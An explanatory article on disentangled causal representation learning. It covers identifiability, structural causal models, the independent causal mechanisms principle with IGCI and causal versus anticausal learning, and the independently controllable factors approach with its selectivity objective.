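# Independent mechanisms and independently controllable factors as principles for learning disentangled causal representations

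## Factors of variation and why they are hard to identify

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to break data down into the separate quantities that determine it. A photograph of a lamp on a table may hold a million pixel values, but a few quantities determine nearly all of them: the lamp's position, orientation and colour, and the light in the room. Researchers call these quantities factors of variation because changes in them account for the differences between pictures. A representation is a shorter list of numbers that a program computes from the picture, and it is disentangled if each number depends on only one factor.

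It is not obvious what counts as a separate factor of variation, because different sets of variables can carry the same information. For example, two mixtures of position and colour could together carry exactly the same information as position and colour themselves. Two principles offer a way to choose between such sets. The principle of independent mechanisms traces factors to separate causal processes that carry no information about one another and do not alter one another. The principle of independently controllable factors counts as a factor anything an agent can change while leaving the rest roughly as it was.

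### Recovering the latent variables

The latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) are quantities that nobody observes directly. A function g, the generator, maps them to an observation x = g(z). Some papers call g the mixing function, and a learned g is usually called a decoder. An encoder f computes an estimate ẑ = f(x) of the latent variables from the observation. In a biological example from Moran and Aragam (2025), *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, x lists the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, and z describes a much smaller number of biological processes that raise and lower the activity of those genes together.

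The learned variables ẑ cannot be expected to equal the true factors z exactly, so the usual target is weaker. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states it as follows: each learned variable ẑⱼ should equal hⱼ(zₖ) for a single true factor zₖ, where hⱼ is an invertible function of one variable and no two learned variables share the same k. The order of the variables remains arbitrary, since nothing in a set of photographs marks colour as the first variable. Their scale is arbitrary too, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature, and hⱼ may even be nonlinear, like a logarithm. *TRACE* (2026) notes that observations alone cannot determine either the order or the scale. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) also defines a stricter target that allows only reordering and multiplication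 by a constant. Under either target, the remaining ambiguity is harmless because changing one learned variable still changes a single factor.

In the definition used in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), a class of models is identifiable if any two models in the class that produce exactly the same distribution of observations also agree on the latent variables, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. So when identifiability fails, more data of the same kind will not help, and two training runs can fit the data equally well but learn incompatible variables.

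### Why reconstruction is not enough

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder squeezes an observation into a short code, the decoder rebuilds the observation from the code, and training shrinks the gap between the original and the rebuilt version. One might hope that a short enough code would force the networks to find the real factors. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), which proposes the principle based on control, shows in one line why this hope fails. Take any invertible transformation T of the code. Replace the encoder f by "f, then T", and the decoder ĝ by "undo T, then ĝ". The rebuilt observation is

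ĝ(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = ĝ(f(x)),

which is what it was before. The error is the same for every x, so training has no reason to prefer one code over the other.

Suppose the observation is a picture of a small square, and the code holds its horizontal position p and its vertical position q. Let T turn these into u = p + q and v = p − q. A decoder that receives u and v can recover p as (u + v)/2 and q as (u − v)/2, and then draw the same picture. But sliding the square to the right changes both u and v, so the new code is no longer disentangled, even though it has lost no information. The 2017 paper reports a test of this kind, with a 2 × 2 pixel square on a 12 × 12 grid. A plain autoencoder redrew the square properly without learning its two coordinates as separate features.

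The argument also holds without autoencoders. Moran and Aragam state it in terms of a generator g with latent variables z. For any invertible function m, the generator g∘m⁻¹ with latent variables m(z) gives the same observations. They point out that a given m is ruled out only if the model forbids either the generator g∘m⁻¹ or the distribution of m(z). Every method of disentangling must rely on one of these restrictions or on richer data.

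Restricting the distribution of the latent variables partly works. Requiring them to be independent Gaussians with variance one rules out many transformations, because they would stretch or skew the distribution. Rotations are still possible, since this distribution is the same in every direction. This is an old problem in factor analysis, where the generator is a matrix. Gresele and colleagues recall that such a linear model is identifiable up to order and scale when the latent variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. With a flexible nonlinear generator, even these conditions are not enough, by an impossibility theorem that later caused considerable trouble for unsupervised methods.

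*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, the decoder in a family of models of binary data is determined up to a rotation as the number of observed variables grows, whatever the distribution of the latent variables. This is a strong result for learning the decoder, but it doesn't solve the problem of disentangling, because a 45-degree rotation turns p and q into u and v, up to a reflection and a change of scale.

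Moran and Aragam describe how the meaning of "disentanglement" changed in machine learning. Earlier work used the term for the search for statistically independent factors. Once it was clear that independence was not enough to identify the factors, researchers moved to definitions based on recovering the true ones, and later began to allow factors that depend on each other. According to *Variance Fingerprints* (2026), the positive results that followed all add information that distinguishes the factors, and each result separates them only as finely as that information does.

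### Structural causal models

Knowledge about cause and effect is one candidate for that information, and the standard language for it is the structural causal model. In the form that Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give, every variable gets its value from an assignment

zᵢ := mᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, uᵢ),

and no chain of causes loops back on itself. The term uᵢ is exogenous noise, the part of zᵢ that its modelled causes do not determine. The noises are statistically independent of one another; if they were not, some further variable would have to explain the dependence, and the model would be missing it. (Usage varies: *Causal Inference* (2025) points out that some authors apply the name to the equations alone, without independent noises.) These assumptions split the joint distribution into a product with one term per variable:

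P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(zₙ | its direct causes).

Each term describes a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. An intervention changes a mechanism from outside. It may set the variable to a constant or only alter the mechanism's function or noise, while the other mechanisms stay the same.

At weather stations, altitude affects temperature but temperature does not affect altitude, so the model has the two assignments altitude := u₁ and temperature := m(altitude, u₂). *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives a cooling rate of roughly 1 °C per 100 metres and uses German stations that lie between 0 and 2,960 metres. The model leaves out latitude, which is a possible common cause because Germany's mountains are all in the south. But a southern position should make high places warmer, and the data show them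 colder, so the direct effect of altitude seems to outweigh any effect of latitude. The direction of causation is not in doubt, because lifting a thermometer with a balloon lowers its reading, while heating a place does not change its altitude.

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified numerical version of the example. Altitudes are Gaussian with mean 1,000 metres and variance 300. At altitude a, temperature is Gaussian with mean (1200 − a)/20 and variance 1/4. This drop of 5 °C per 100 metres is far too steep, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. Temperature then has overall mean 10 and variance 1, and its covariance with altitude is −15. A station that happens to read 12 °C therefore lies, on average, at 970 metres. Only the causal model distinguishes this case from one in which somebody heats a randomly chosen place to 12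 °C, which leaves its expected altitude at 1,000 metres.

In a second country with the same physics, suppose the stations lie closer together in height, with a variance of 100 instead of 300. The law from altitude to temperature is unchanged, but the reverse relation is different. A station one degree warmer is now expected to be 10 metres lower, compared with 15 metres in the first country. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point about Austria and Switzerland, which have different distributions of altitude but should have nearly the same law P(temperature | altitude). In the product P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude), the second factor therefore carries over between countries. The product P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature) describes either country just as accurately, but neither of its factors carries over. Within a single country the two products are equal, so no amount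 of data from that country can distinguish them by fit alone.

In representation learning, altitude and temperature would be hidden. In webcam pictures of mountain villages, for example, height shows in the vegetation and warmth in the melting snow. The structural causal model produces the latent variables z, and the generator turns z into the picture. Moran and Aragam stress that interventions should be defined on z, since changing one pixel means little, while turning an object changes thousands of pixels together. A learner must also identify both the latent variables and the causal arrows between them, because identifying one does not identify the other.

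### Four meanings of "independent"

Papers on disentanglement use the word "independent" in at least four senses, and altitude and temperature are independent in some of them but not in others.

Two variables are statistically independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. If altitude and temperature were independent, P(altitude, temperature) would equal P(altitude) × P(temperature), but a warm reading suggests a low station. They are dependent even though the noises u₁ and u₂ are independent, because u₁ sets the altitude and the altitude affects the temperature.

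Independence of mechanisms concerns the laws that produce the values. The distribution of altitudes reflects where people put weather stations, and the law from altitude to temperature reflects the physics of the atmosphere. Knowing one does not help you work out the other, and changing one does not change the other. The mechanisms are therefore independent, or nearly so, even though the values are strongly dependent. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) describes this kind of independence as the absence of fine-tuning, so it could fail if settlers had looked for sites where the average temperature was a pleasant 10 °C. A list of town altitudes would then reveal something about the law.

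A heater raises the temperature of a place without changing its altitude, so temperature is separately controllable. No simple action controls altitude separately, because raising the thermometer also cools it. To keep the temperature constant, an agent would need to carry a heater up in a balloon and adjust it on the way. Separate control and statistical independence can also differ in the other direction. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) gives an example in which two variables both depend on a third and become independent once an intervention sets the third. According to the paper, independence after an intervention neither requires nor follows from independence in the observed data.

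These senses of independence are easy to confuse. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that split the internal activity of a language model into many features. It increases the activity of the features for one concept and measures the effect on other concepts. The paper describes this as a test of independent mechanisms, though it directly measures separate control. The features changed their own concept, but they also changed unrelated ones by a significant amount. Scores based on correlation cannot show whether such side effects occur. The pattern was much the same when concepts in the training data had correlations of up to 0.9, which suggests that statistical dependence was not the main cause.

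The remaining sense concerns whether two latent variables affect the observation in separate ways through the generator g. This can be checked with the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of g. Each column gives how far, and in which direction, the observation moves when one latent variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a display draws each weather station as a dot, with altitude moving the dot to the right and temperature moving it up. The generator is x₁ = altitude, x₂ = temperature, and its Jacobian has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. On a skewed display with x₁ = altitude + temperature and x₂ = temperature, the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 1, so the two influences overlap, even though the stations and the correlation between altitude and temperature are the same on both displays.

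For a nonlinear generator, the columns of the Jacobian change from point to point. Gresele and colleagues use the map from a radius r and an angle θ to a point on the plane, x₁ = r cos θ and x₂ = r sin θ. The column for the radius is (cos θ, sin θ), which points away from the centre. The column for the angle is (−r sin θ, r cos θ), which points along the circle and grows with r. Their dot product is −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0, so the columns stay at right angles everywhere, even as both rotate with θ. Gresele and colleagues call each column a mechanism, a broader use of the word than in causal models, where it means a conditional distribution. Orthogonality is one way to make "separate influence" precise. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) considers several others, including the requirement that each factor affect its own set of pixels. None of these criteria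 depends on how the latent variables are distributed, so even strongly correlated factors, such as altitude and temperature, can satisfy them.

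## Factors as products of independent mechanisms

Altitude and temperature are one example of the independent causal mechanisms (ICM) principle, a general claim about how the world produces data. Schölkopf and colleagues take its wording from earlier work, including a 2017 textbook by Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Each module is the mechanism of one variable.

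The principle of independent mechanisms has two separate requirements: mechanisms must neither influence nor inform each other. The first means that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The second means that knowing one mechanism reveals nothing about the others. Two machines made from the same blueprint meet only the first requirement, because a mechanic can adjust one without affecting the other, but anyone who has taken one apart knows how the other works. In a system of two variables, the principle reduces to the claim that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect are independent in both senses.

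*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the ICM principle does not require the variables themselves to be statistically independent. Altitude and temperature, for example, are dependent. Schölkopf and colleagues treat independence of the noise terms as a special case of the principle. The principle goes further, because independent noise does not restrict how the terms of the joint distribution relate to one another. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) therefore treats the possibility of changing one mechanism alone as part of what a structural causal model means, and the ICM principle as an additional conjecture about how nature is organised.

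Vision depends on a similar assumption. The brain treats an object and the viewer's position as unrelated, which is nearly always right. Schölkopf and colleagues note that this assumption fails at accidental viewpoints, where separate parts of a scene happen to line up in the flat image and create an optical illusion. As the viewer walks around the object, the viewpoint changes while the object and the lighting stay the same, which lets the brain work out the three-dimensional shape even with one eye. A disentangled representation of a picture should also separate shape, viewpoint and lighting. The ICM principle gives a reason to count them as separate factors, because different processes set them.

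### Autonomy, modularity and the toaster

The idea that mechanisms do not influence each other comes from econometrics. In the 1940s Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a model of the economy would leave the others as they were. For example, a frost that ruins the coffee harvest changes how much growers supply at each price, but not how much drinkers want to buy at each price. Economists called such relations autonomous. Schölkopf and colleagues note that Kevin Hoover credits Herbert Simon with defining the true causal order as the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention, and that Judea Pearl later discussed autonomy at length in his work on causal models. Pearl suggested that causal discovery might work best in studies that follow a system while conditions vary slightly, because the variation destroys accidental independencies and preserves structural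 ones.

Philosophers usually call the same idea modularity. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the causal Markov condition, which lets a joint distribution split into mechanisms. Under this condition, a variable is statistically independent, given its direct causes, of everything that is not one of its effects. Using modularity as a premise, they argued that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating effects is already committed to the condition.

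Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, objects that many real systems are not modular. She distinguishes two ways in which a system might be. In the first, another system could exist with exactly the same laws, except for the laws that govern one chosen effect. In the second, each effect already has a cause of its own that acts on it without also causing the others independently. Her target is the second, in linear systems without randomness in their laws:

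x₁ = u₁, x₂ = a₂₁x₁ + u₂, x₃ = a₃₁x₁ + a₃₂x₂ + u₃, …

The u's vary independently of one another, and none of them is always zero. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient", because an experimenter can measure the effect of x₁ by varying u₁ and holding the other u's fixed.

Cartwright's counterexample is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and closes a circuit. A magnet then attracts a catch, the catch releases a lever, and the lever pushes up the rack and breaks the circuit. Since bolts hold the rack to the lever, the rack moves exactly as the lever does, and no further cause can move the rack alone. Cartwright does not count the bolts as such a cause, because they explain why the toaster obeys the laws it does and are not among the causes at work under those laws. Even if they did count, they would not vary independently, because one design fixes the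 bolts, the plate and the sensor together. She adds that if causation required modularity, either nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse, or the events inside such a bomb would not be causes and effects.

Cartwright also considers why people are drawn to the opposite view, that causation is limited to modular systems. One explanation, which she credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine, is that they confuse a convenient test for causation with what makes a causal claim true. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the effect c of x₁ on a later variable, and uses u₁ to change x₁ by a known amount. If u₁ also affects the later variable by other routes, the change in that variable divided by the change in x₁ is c + A, where A is the contribution of the other routes. The experimenter needs to know A to find c in any system, including a modular one, where A is zero. Cartwright therefore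 thinks that the simpler test available in modular systems doesn't justify limiting causation to them.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and rebuilt it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition would bring spontaneous correlations, which people who use causes to manipulate effects do not expect. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) showed that the argument was invalid as stated and that its conclusion was weaker than the condition they wanted. A different definition of modularity would make the argument valid, but according to the comment, the repaired version probably offers little new insight. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, objected to the argument's premise. She read it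 as requiring only that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, not that people can use causes to manipulate effects.

The toaster seems to me a strong example in favor of Cartwright's view that not all causation is modular, since its lever plainly moves its rack.

A program that learns representations only needs the factors in its own data to have separate mechanisms; it doesn't need every system to be modular. Whether this assumption holds depends on the domain, and it may hold for weather stations but fail for toasters. In pictures of working toasters, the lever and the rack always move together, so a single latent variable describes both. Pictures that include toasters with missing bolts would need two. The number of factors therefore depends on which changes to the system one allows. Schölkopf and colleagues likewise suggest that a causal model should come with a set of possible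 interventions.

### Shared information as compression

The other requirement, that mechanisms contain no information about each other, needs a definition of information. The usual definition applies to random variables, but a mechanism is a single fixed object and has no distribution of its own. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, measure information by compression instead. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a bit string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a probability distribution, *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) defines K as the length of the shortest program that takes a value and a precision and outputs the value's probability to that precision.

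Two strings s and t share the information

I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t),

which is the number of bits that one saves by compressing them together. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) calls two mechanisms independent when this saving is zero. The two machines with a common blueprint are far from independent in this sense, since a description of the first makes the second almost free.

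Janzing and Schölkopf turn this into a condition on causal graphs, which Lemeire and Dirkx had already formulated. A graph is acceptable only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of the shortest descriptions of its mechanisms, one after another:

K(P(z₁, …, zₙ)) = K(P(z₁ | its direct causes)) + … + K(P(zₙ | its direct causes)).

The equation holds up to a constant that does not depend on the distribution. If no graph satisfies it, all the graphs are rejected, and the reason may be a hidden common cause, biased selection of the data or a causal loop.

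One of their examples shows how the condition can reveal a causal direction. In a concrete version, X is a lamp's switch, which is off (−1) or on (+1) equally often, and Y is the reading of a light meter. The reading is Gaussian with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. With μ = 10, λ = 3 and σ = 1, readings cluster around 7 when the lamp is off and around 13 when it is on. In the causal direction, P(X) is a fair coin and needs almost no description, while P(Y | X) needs the three numbers μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, P(Y) has two humps and needs the same three numbers. The probability that the lamp is on, given a reading y, is

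P(X = 1 | y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

which needs μ again, along with λ/σ². The two reverse terms share information, so the condition rules out the hypothesis that the reading causes the switch position.

If the readings controlled the switch, the match between the distribution of readings and the curve for the switch would be a strange coincidence. The readings have peaks at 7 and 13, and the curve crosses one half at 10, midway between them, with exactly the steepness needed for the readings with the lamp on to form a Gaussian. A curve chosen without regard to the peaks might cross at 12, and then those readings would not be Gaussian.

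A counting argument suggests why this asymmetry should be common. Suppose the distribution of the cause is one of N possibilities and the mechanism is one of M. The reverse terms, which are the distribution of the effect and the reverse conditional, each depend on both, so each can take up to N × M forms. Together, the reverse terms have a description at most about twice as long as that of the causal terms, because a program that has the joint distribution can compute either reverse term.

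*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains why compressing the observations is not enough to tell cause from effect. Describing x first and then y given x takes as many bits, up to a constant, as describing y first and then x given y. The symmetry breaks only when one must describe each mechanism separately, without using the other.

No program can compute K for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever stop. Finding a short program therefore gives only an upper limit on K. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that distributions raise another difficulty, because the probability that a coin lands heads might have a very long description, or be impossible to compute, but it would be odd to call the coin complex for that reason. One remedy is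 to describe probabilities only to a limited accuracy.

In practice, researchers replace K with something they can compute. One approach measures description length within a chosen class of models, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) connects the search for the simplest factorisation with Bayesian model selection. Additive-noise methods assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, a form that usually fits in only one direction. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) calls the principle informal and lists several ways to make it concrete. One, for time series, checks whether the frequencies a filter amplifies are uncorrelated with those that are strong in its input. Each substitute detects only certain kinds of shared information, so a poor result may be due to the substitute's limits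 rather than a flaw in the principle.

### Information-geometric causal inference

According to Gresele and colleagues, the substitute closest to the problem of recovering latent variables through a deterministic generator is information-geometric causal inference (IGCI). It was designed for a simpler problem, in which both variables are visible and only the direction is unknown. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, assume that Y = f(X) without any noise, where f is increasing and maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. If X is the cause, its density p(x) should have nothing to do with the slope f′(x). They express this as a covariance:

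Cov(log f′, p) = ∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx − ∫ log f′(x) dx = 0,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In other words, the common values of the cause should not tend to lie where the function is steep, or where it is flat. They call the justification of this equation the most delicate part of their theory.

If the equation holds, the corresponding covariance in the reverse direction is positive unless f is a straight line. Where f is flat, many values of X map to a small range of Y, so the density of Y is high where the inverse of f is steep.

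For example, a dimmer's dial position X and brightness Y both run from 0 to 1. Brightness rises with slope 1/2 over the first half of the dial and slope 3/2 over the second half. People leave the dial in the first and third quarters three times as often as in the second and fourth. The density of Y is the density of X divided by the slope.

| Quarter of the dial | Density of X | Log-slope of f | Range of Y | Density of Y | Log-slope of the inverse |
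|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | −0.693 | 0 to 0.125 | 3 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.25 to 0.625 | 1 | −0.405 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.625 to 1 | 0.333 | −0.405 |

From dial to brightness, the average of density times log-slope is −0.144. The average log-slope is also −0.144, so the covariance is zero. From brightness to dial, the averages must weight each row by the length of its range of Y. They are 0.144 and −0.131, so the covariance is 0.275. If brightness were the cause, its most common values would happen to lie where the inverse function is steep.

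IGCI infers the causal direction from the first integral alone, ∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx. This equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, and a higher entropy means a more even spread. If the result is negative, the method infers that X is the cause. Here it is −0.144, so the method correctly identifies the dial position as the cause. The reasoning is that a function adds its own irregularity to that of the cause. Measured as relative entropy from the uniform distribution, the irregularity is 0.131 for the dial positions, 0.144 for the function, and 0.275, their sum, for the brightness.

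IGCI's inference depends on the independence assumption. Suppose people prefer bright light and leave the dial in the upper half three times as often as in the lower half. The density of X is then 0.5 over the slow half and 1.5 over the quick half, so the density of Y is 1 everywhere. The integral becomes +0.131, and IGCI wrongly infers that brightness causes the dial position, although the dimmer has not changed. This kind of failure is plausible because people choose a dial position for the brightness it gives.

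IGCI has not been reliable on real data. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* introduced a benchmark of 100 pairs of variables with known causal directions, from 37 datasets, and tested IGCI on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. The original versions of IGCI did better than chance, but were less accurate than the roughly 80% reported in earlier work. The larger number of pairs may explain the difference, as may the lower weight that the new study gave to related pairs from the same dataset.

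The accuracy was also sensitive to tiny amounts of noise. When the variables had a standard deviation of 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth reduced the original versions of IGCI to chance accuracy if they used a uniform reference distribution. Noise that small should not affect a causal conclusion, but it does separate values that rounding had made equal. This suggests that some of the apparent success came from how the method treated repeated values. One version that withstood such changes compared each variable's standard deviation with its range. It was among the best versions of IGCI on the real pairs, but no better than chance on simulated ones.

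Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of reference distribution. With a Gaussian reference, it ranged from below chance to above 90% on simulated data, with the high figures coming from simulations where the cause was nearly Gaussian. IGCI did poorly even on simulations with little noise, which should have suited it, because their functions were either nearly linear or not invertible.

An additive-noise method did better overall, with an accuracy of 63%, give or take 10 points, on the real pairs. It fits a curve in each direction and prefers the direction in which the leftover errors depend less on the input. The study compared 37 methods and estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant, but its benchmark amounted to only 37 pairs after weighting. The evidence that any of these methods beats chance on real data was therefore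 weak. The IGCI results reflect the limits of the method more than those of the ICM principle, since many real relationships are too noisy or too close to linear for IGCI.

### Causal and anticausal learning

The ICM principle also leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning that does not require measuring the complexity of a mechanism. In semi-supervised learning, a program learns to predict Y from X using a few labelled examples, which give both values, and many unlabelled ones, which give only X. The unlabelled examples improve the estimate of P(X). This helps to predict Y only if P(X) contains information about P(Y | X).

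*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) argues that whether unlabelled examples of X help predict Y depends on the causal direction. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) is a mechanism and P(X) is the distribution of its input. By the principle of independent mechanisms, neither carries information about the other, so unlabelled examples should not help. If Y causes X, the independent pair is P(Y) and P(X | Y), and P(X) may well carry information about P(Y | X). The paper calls this second case anticausal learning. Recognising handwritten digits is an example, since a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

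In the lamp and light meter example, a list of meter readings without switch positions still has humps at 7 and 13, and these determine the curve for guessing the switch position from a reading. Labels are needed only to tell which hump means "on". A list of switch positions without readings, however, contains no information about how bright the lamp is.

The causal direction also determines what a program can reuse when conditions change. If X causes Y, P(Y | X) stays the same when the distribution of X changes, as with the law relating altitude to temperature. In the anticausal case, where Y causes X, a change in P(Y) alters P(Y | X), but P(X | Y) stays the same and Bayes' rule gives the new prediction. Suppose people are twice as likely to produce a certain smudge when writing a 7 as when writing a 1. If the two digits are equally common, the smudge is a 7 with probability 2/3. If 1s become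 four times as common as 7s and handwriting stays the same, the probability falls to 1/3.

To test the prediction about unlabelled data, Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed published results from three sources. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and grouped those with a hidden common cause with the anticausal ones, because unlabelled data might help there too. The first source compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight datasets, with 100 labelled examples each. Unlabelled data gave no significant improvement on the one causal dataset, but helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones. The comparison was limited by its small size. The semi-supervised methods could also use the test inputs during training, and they were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers, so the unlabelled data were not the only difference between them.

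The second source avoided both problems. It tested self-training with six classifiers on 26 datasets. In self-training, a classifier adds its own predictions on unlabelled examples to its training data, so without unlabelled examples it is the same as the original classifier. Self-training did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal datasets, but it helped on several of the others.

The third source covered predicting numerical values on 31 datasets. The researchers assigned causal directions before they analysed the results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The first p-value is the lowest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets. The second does not rule out a small benefit, which nine datasets could easily fail to show. The causal directions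 were subjective judgements, and about half of the datasets were too unclear to classify. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) emphasises that the principle makes a benefit from semi-supervised learning possible in the anticausal direction but does not guarantee one. It uses the reverse covariance from IGCI to measure the shared information in the noise-free case. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) notes that the earlier evidence came from small numerical datasets, and examines language processing, where inputs and outputs are far more complex and hidden common causes may be strong. Its experiment on deciphering text and its review of published results both show the same pattern as the earlier evidence.

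This asymmetry is encouraging for disentanglement. Factors cause observations, so an encoder that infers factors from images works in the anticausal direction. Unlabelled images can provide useful information in this direction, but not enough to identify the factors without further restrictions.

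## Factors as what an agent can change separately

A program that can act can run experiments that a fixed set of pictures does not allow. For example, it can flip a switch and see which parts of the next picture change. In *Independently Controllable Features*, Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) proposed using such experiments to find factors of variation. Their learner is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action for a given observation.

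The hypothesis is that for some factors there is a policy and a learnable feature such that the policy changes that feature and little else. A feature is one coordinate of the encoder's code. The position of a box is such a factor if the agent can push the box without disturbing anything else. The first two papers, from March and August 2017, make this claim about some factors. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, at one point extend it to most factors.

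*Independently Controllable Factors*, the August paper, presents control as an alternative to the assumption, used in variational autoencoders and nonlinear independent component analysis, that latent variables are statistically independent. Factors can be controlled separately even when they are correlated. For example, temperature and altitude are correlated, but a heater changes temperature without changing altitude. The paper acknowledges that its own assumption also seems strong, and compares it to a regulariser, an extra constraint that makes a hard learning problem better defined.

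### Selectivity

To turn the hypothesis into something a network can learn from, Bengio and colleagues defined the selectivity of a feature. Let x be the observation before action a, x′ the observation after it, and f_k the k-th feature. Then

sel(x, a, k) = E[ |f_k(x′) − f_k(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x′) − fⱼ(x)| ],

where the sum runs over all features and the average E covers any randomness in what the action does. Suppose there are two features, and an action changes the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. The total change is 1, so the first feature has a selectivity of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Changes ten times as large would give the same values, because selectivity is a share. It reaches 1 when only one feature changes.

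This breaks the tie that reconstruction leaves open. Take the small square at position (p, q) again, with its mixed code u = p + q, v = p − q. A step to the right changes p by 1 and leaves q alone, so p has a selectivity of 1. The same step changes both u and v by 1, so each has a selectivity of one half. A step up also splits the change equally between u and v. With moves along the two axes, then, no policy can raise the selectivity of a mixed feature above one half. (With diagonal moves only, the mixed code would do better, so the answer depends on which actions the agent has.)

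The shares for any one action add up to 1. Two policies that rely on the same action therefore cannot both score well, which pushes different features towards different effects.

A variant called directed selectivity drops the absolute value in the numerator, so a policy gains only by raising its feature. This is useful when raising and lowering a quantity require different actions, such as moving right and moving left.

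### The objective and the training loop

Selectivity alone gives no reason to represent things that the agent cannot change. The August paper therefore adds it to the usual autoencoder error. With encoder f, decoder ĝ and one policy π_k for each feature, training minimises

E[ ½‖x − ĝ(f(x))‖² ] − λ Σ_k E[ Σₐ π_k(a | x) sel(x, a, k) ].

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the selectivity that each policy achieves for its own feature, weighted by λ. The March version uses the logarithm of selectivity, which penalises small shares heavily. The natural logarithm is −0.105 for a share of 0.9 and −2.303 for a share of 0.1.

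Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take an observation from the environment.
2. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error.
3. For each k, adjust the encoder to raise the selectivity of feature k under policy k.
4. Adjust policy k so that it more often chooses actions that change feature k selectively.

The second step uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a network to find how each weight affects the result. So does the third, with the average over actions estimated from samples. The fourth is different in the August paper because choosing an action is a random draw from a short list, and no derivative passes through the draw. The paper uses REINFORCE, a method that estimates the gradient from the score each sampled action earned:

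(sel(x, a, k) − b(x)) ∇ log π_k(a | x).

Here b(x) is a baseline, such as the average score. If the baseline is 0.5, an action with a selectivity of 0.9 becomes more likely and one with 0.1 becomes less likely. Bengio and colleagues had used backpropagation for the policies as well, which is feasible when there are few enough actions to compute the expected score as a sum over all of them. They mentioned REINFORCE as the more general option.

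Features and policies adapt to each other. The agent receives no external reward and is not told the true factors, but someone must choose the number of features in advance.

### From numbered features to embeddings

A numbered list of features works if the same few objects appear in every scene. In a more realistic world, an agent might change an enormous number of things, but only a few of them are in any one room. The August paper therefore replaces the number k with a learned embedding, a vector φ that a network generates from the current code h = f(x) and random noise. In a room with a light switch, one such vector could represent the light, and a policy that takes this vector as input would learn to flip the switch.

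Selectivity now needs a score A(h′, h, φ) for how well the change from h to h′ matches φ. The 2018 paper defines it as

S(h, φ) = E[ log ( A(h′, h, φ) / E_φ′[A(h′, h, φ′)] ) ],

where h′ is the code after the policy for φ has run, and the denominator averages the score over the other embeddings that the network might have proposed. A high value means that the change fits the chosen embedding better than it fits the alternatives.

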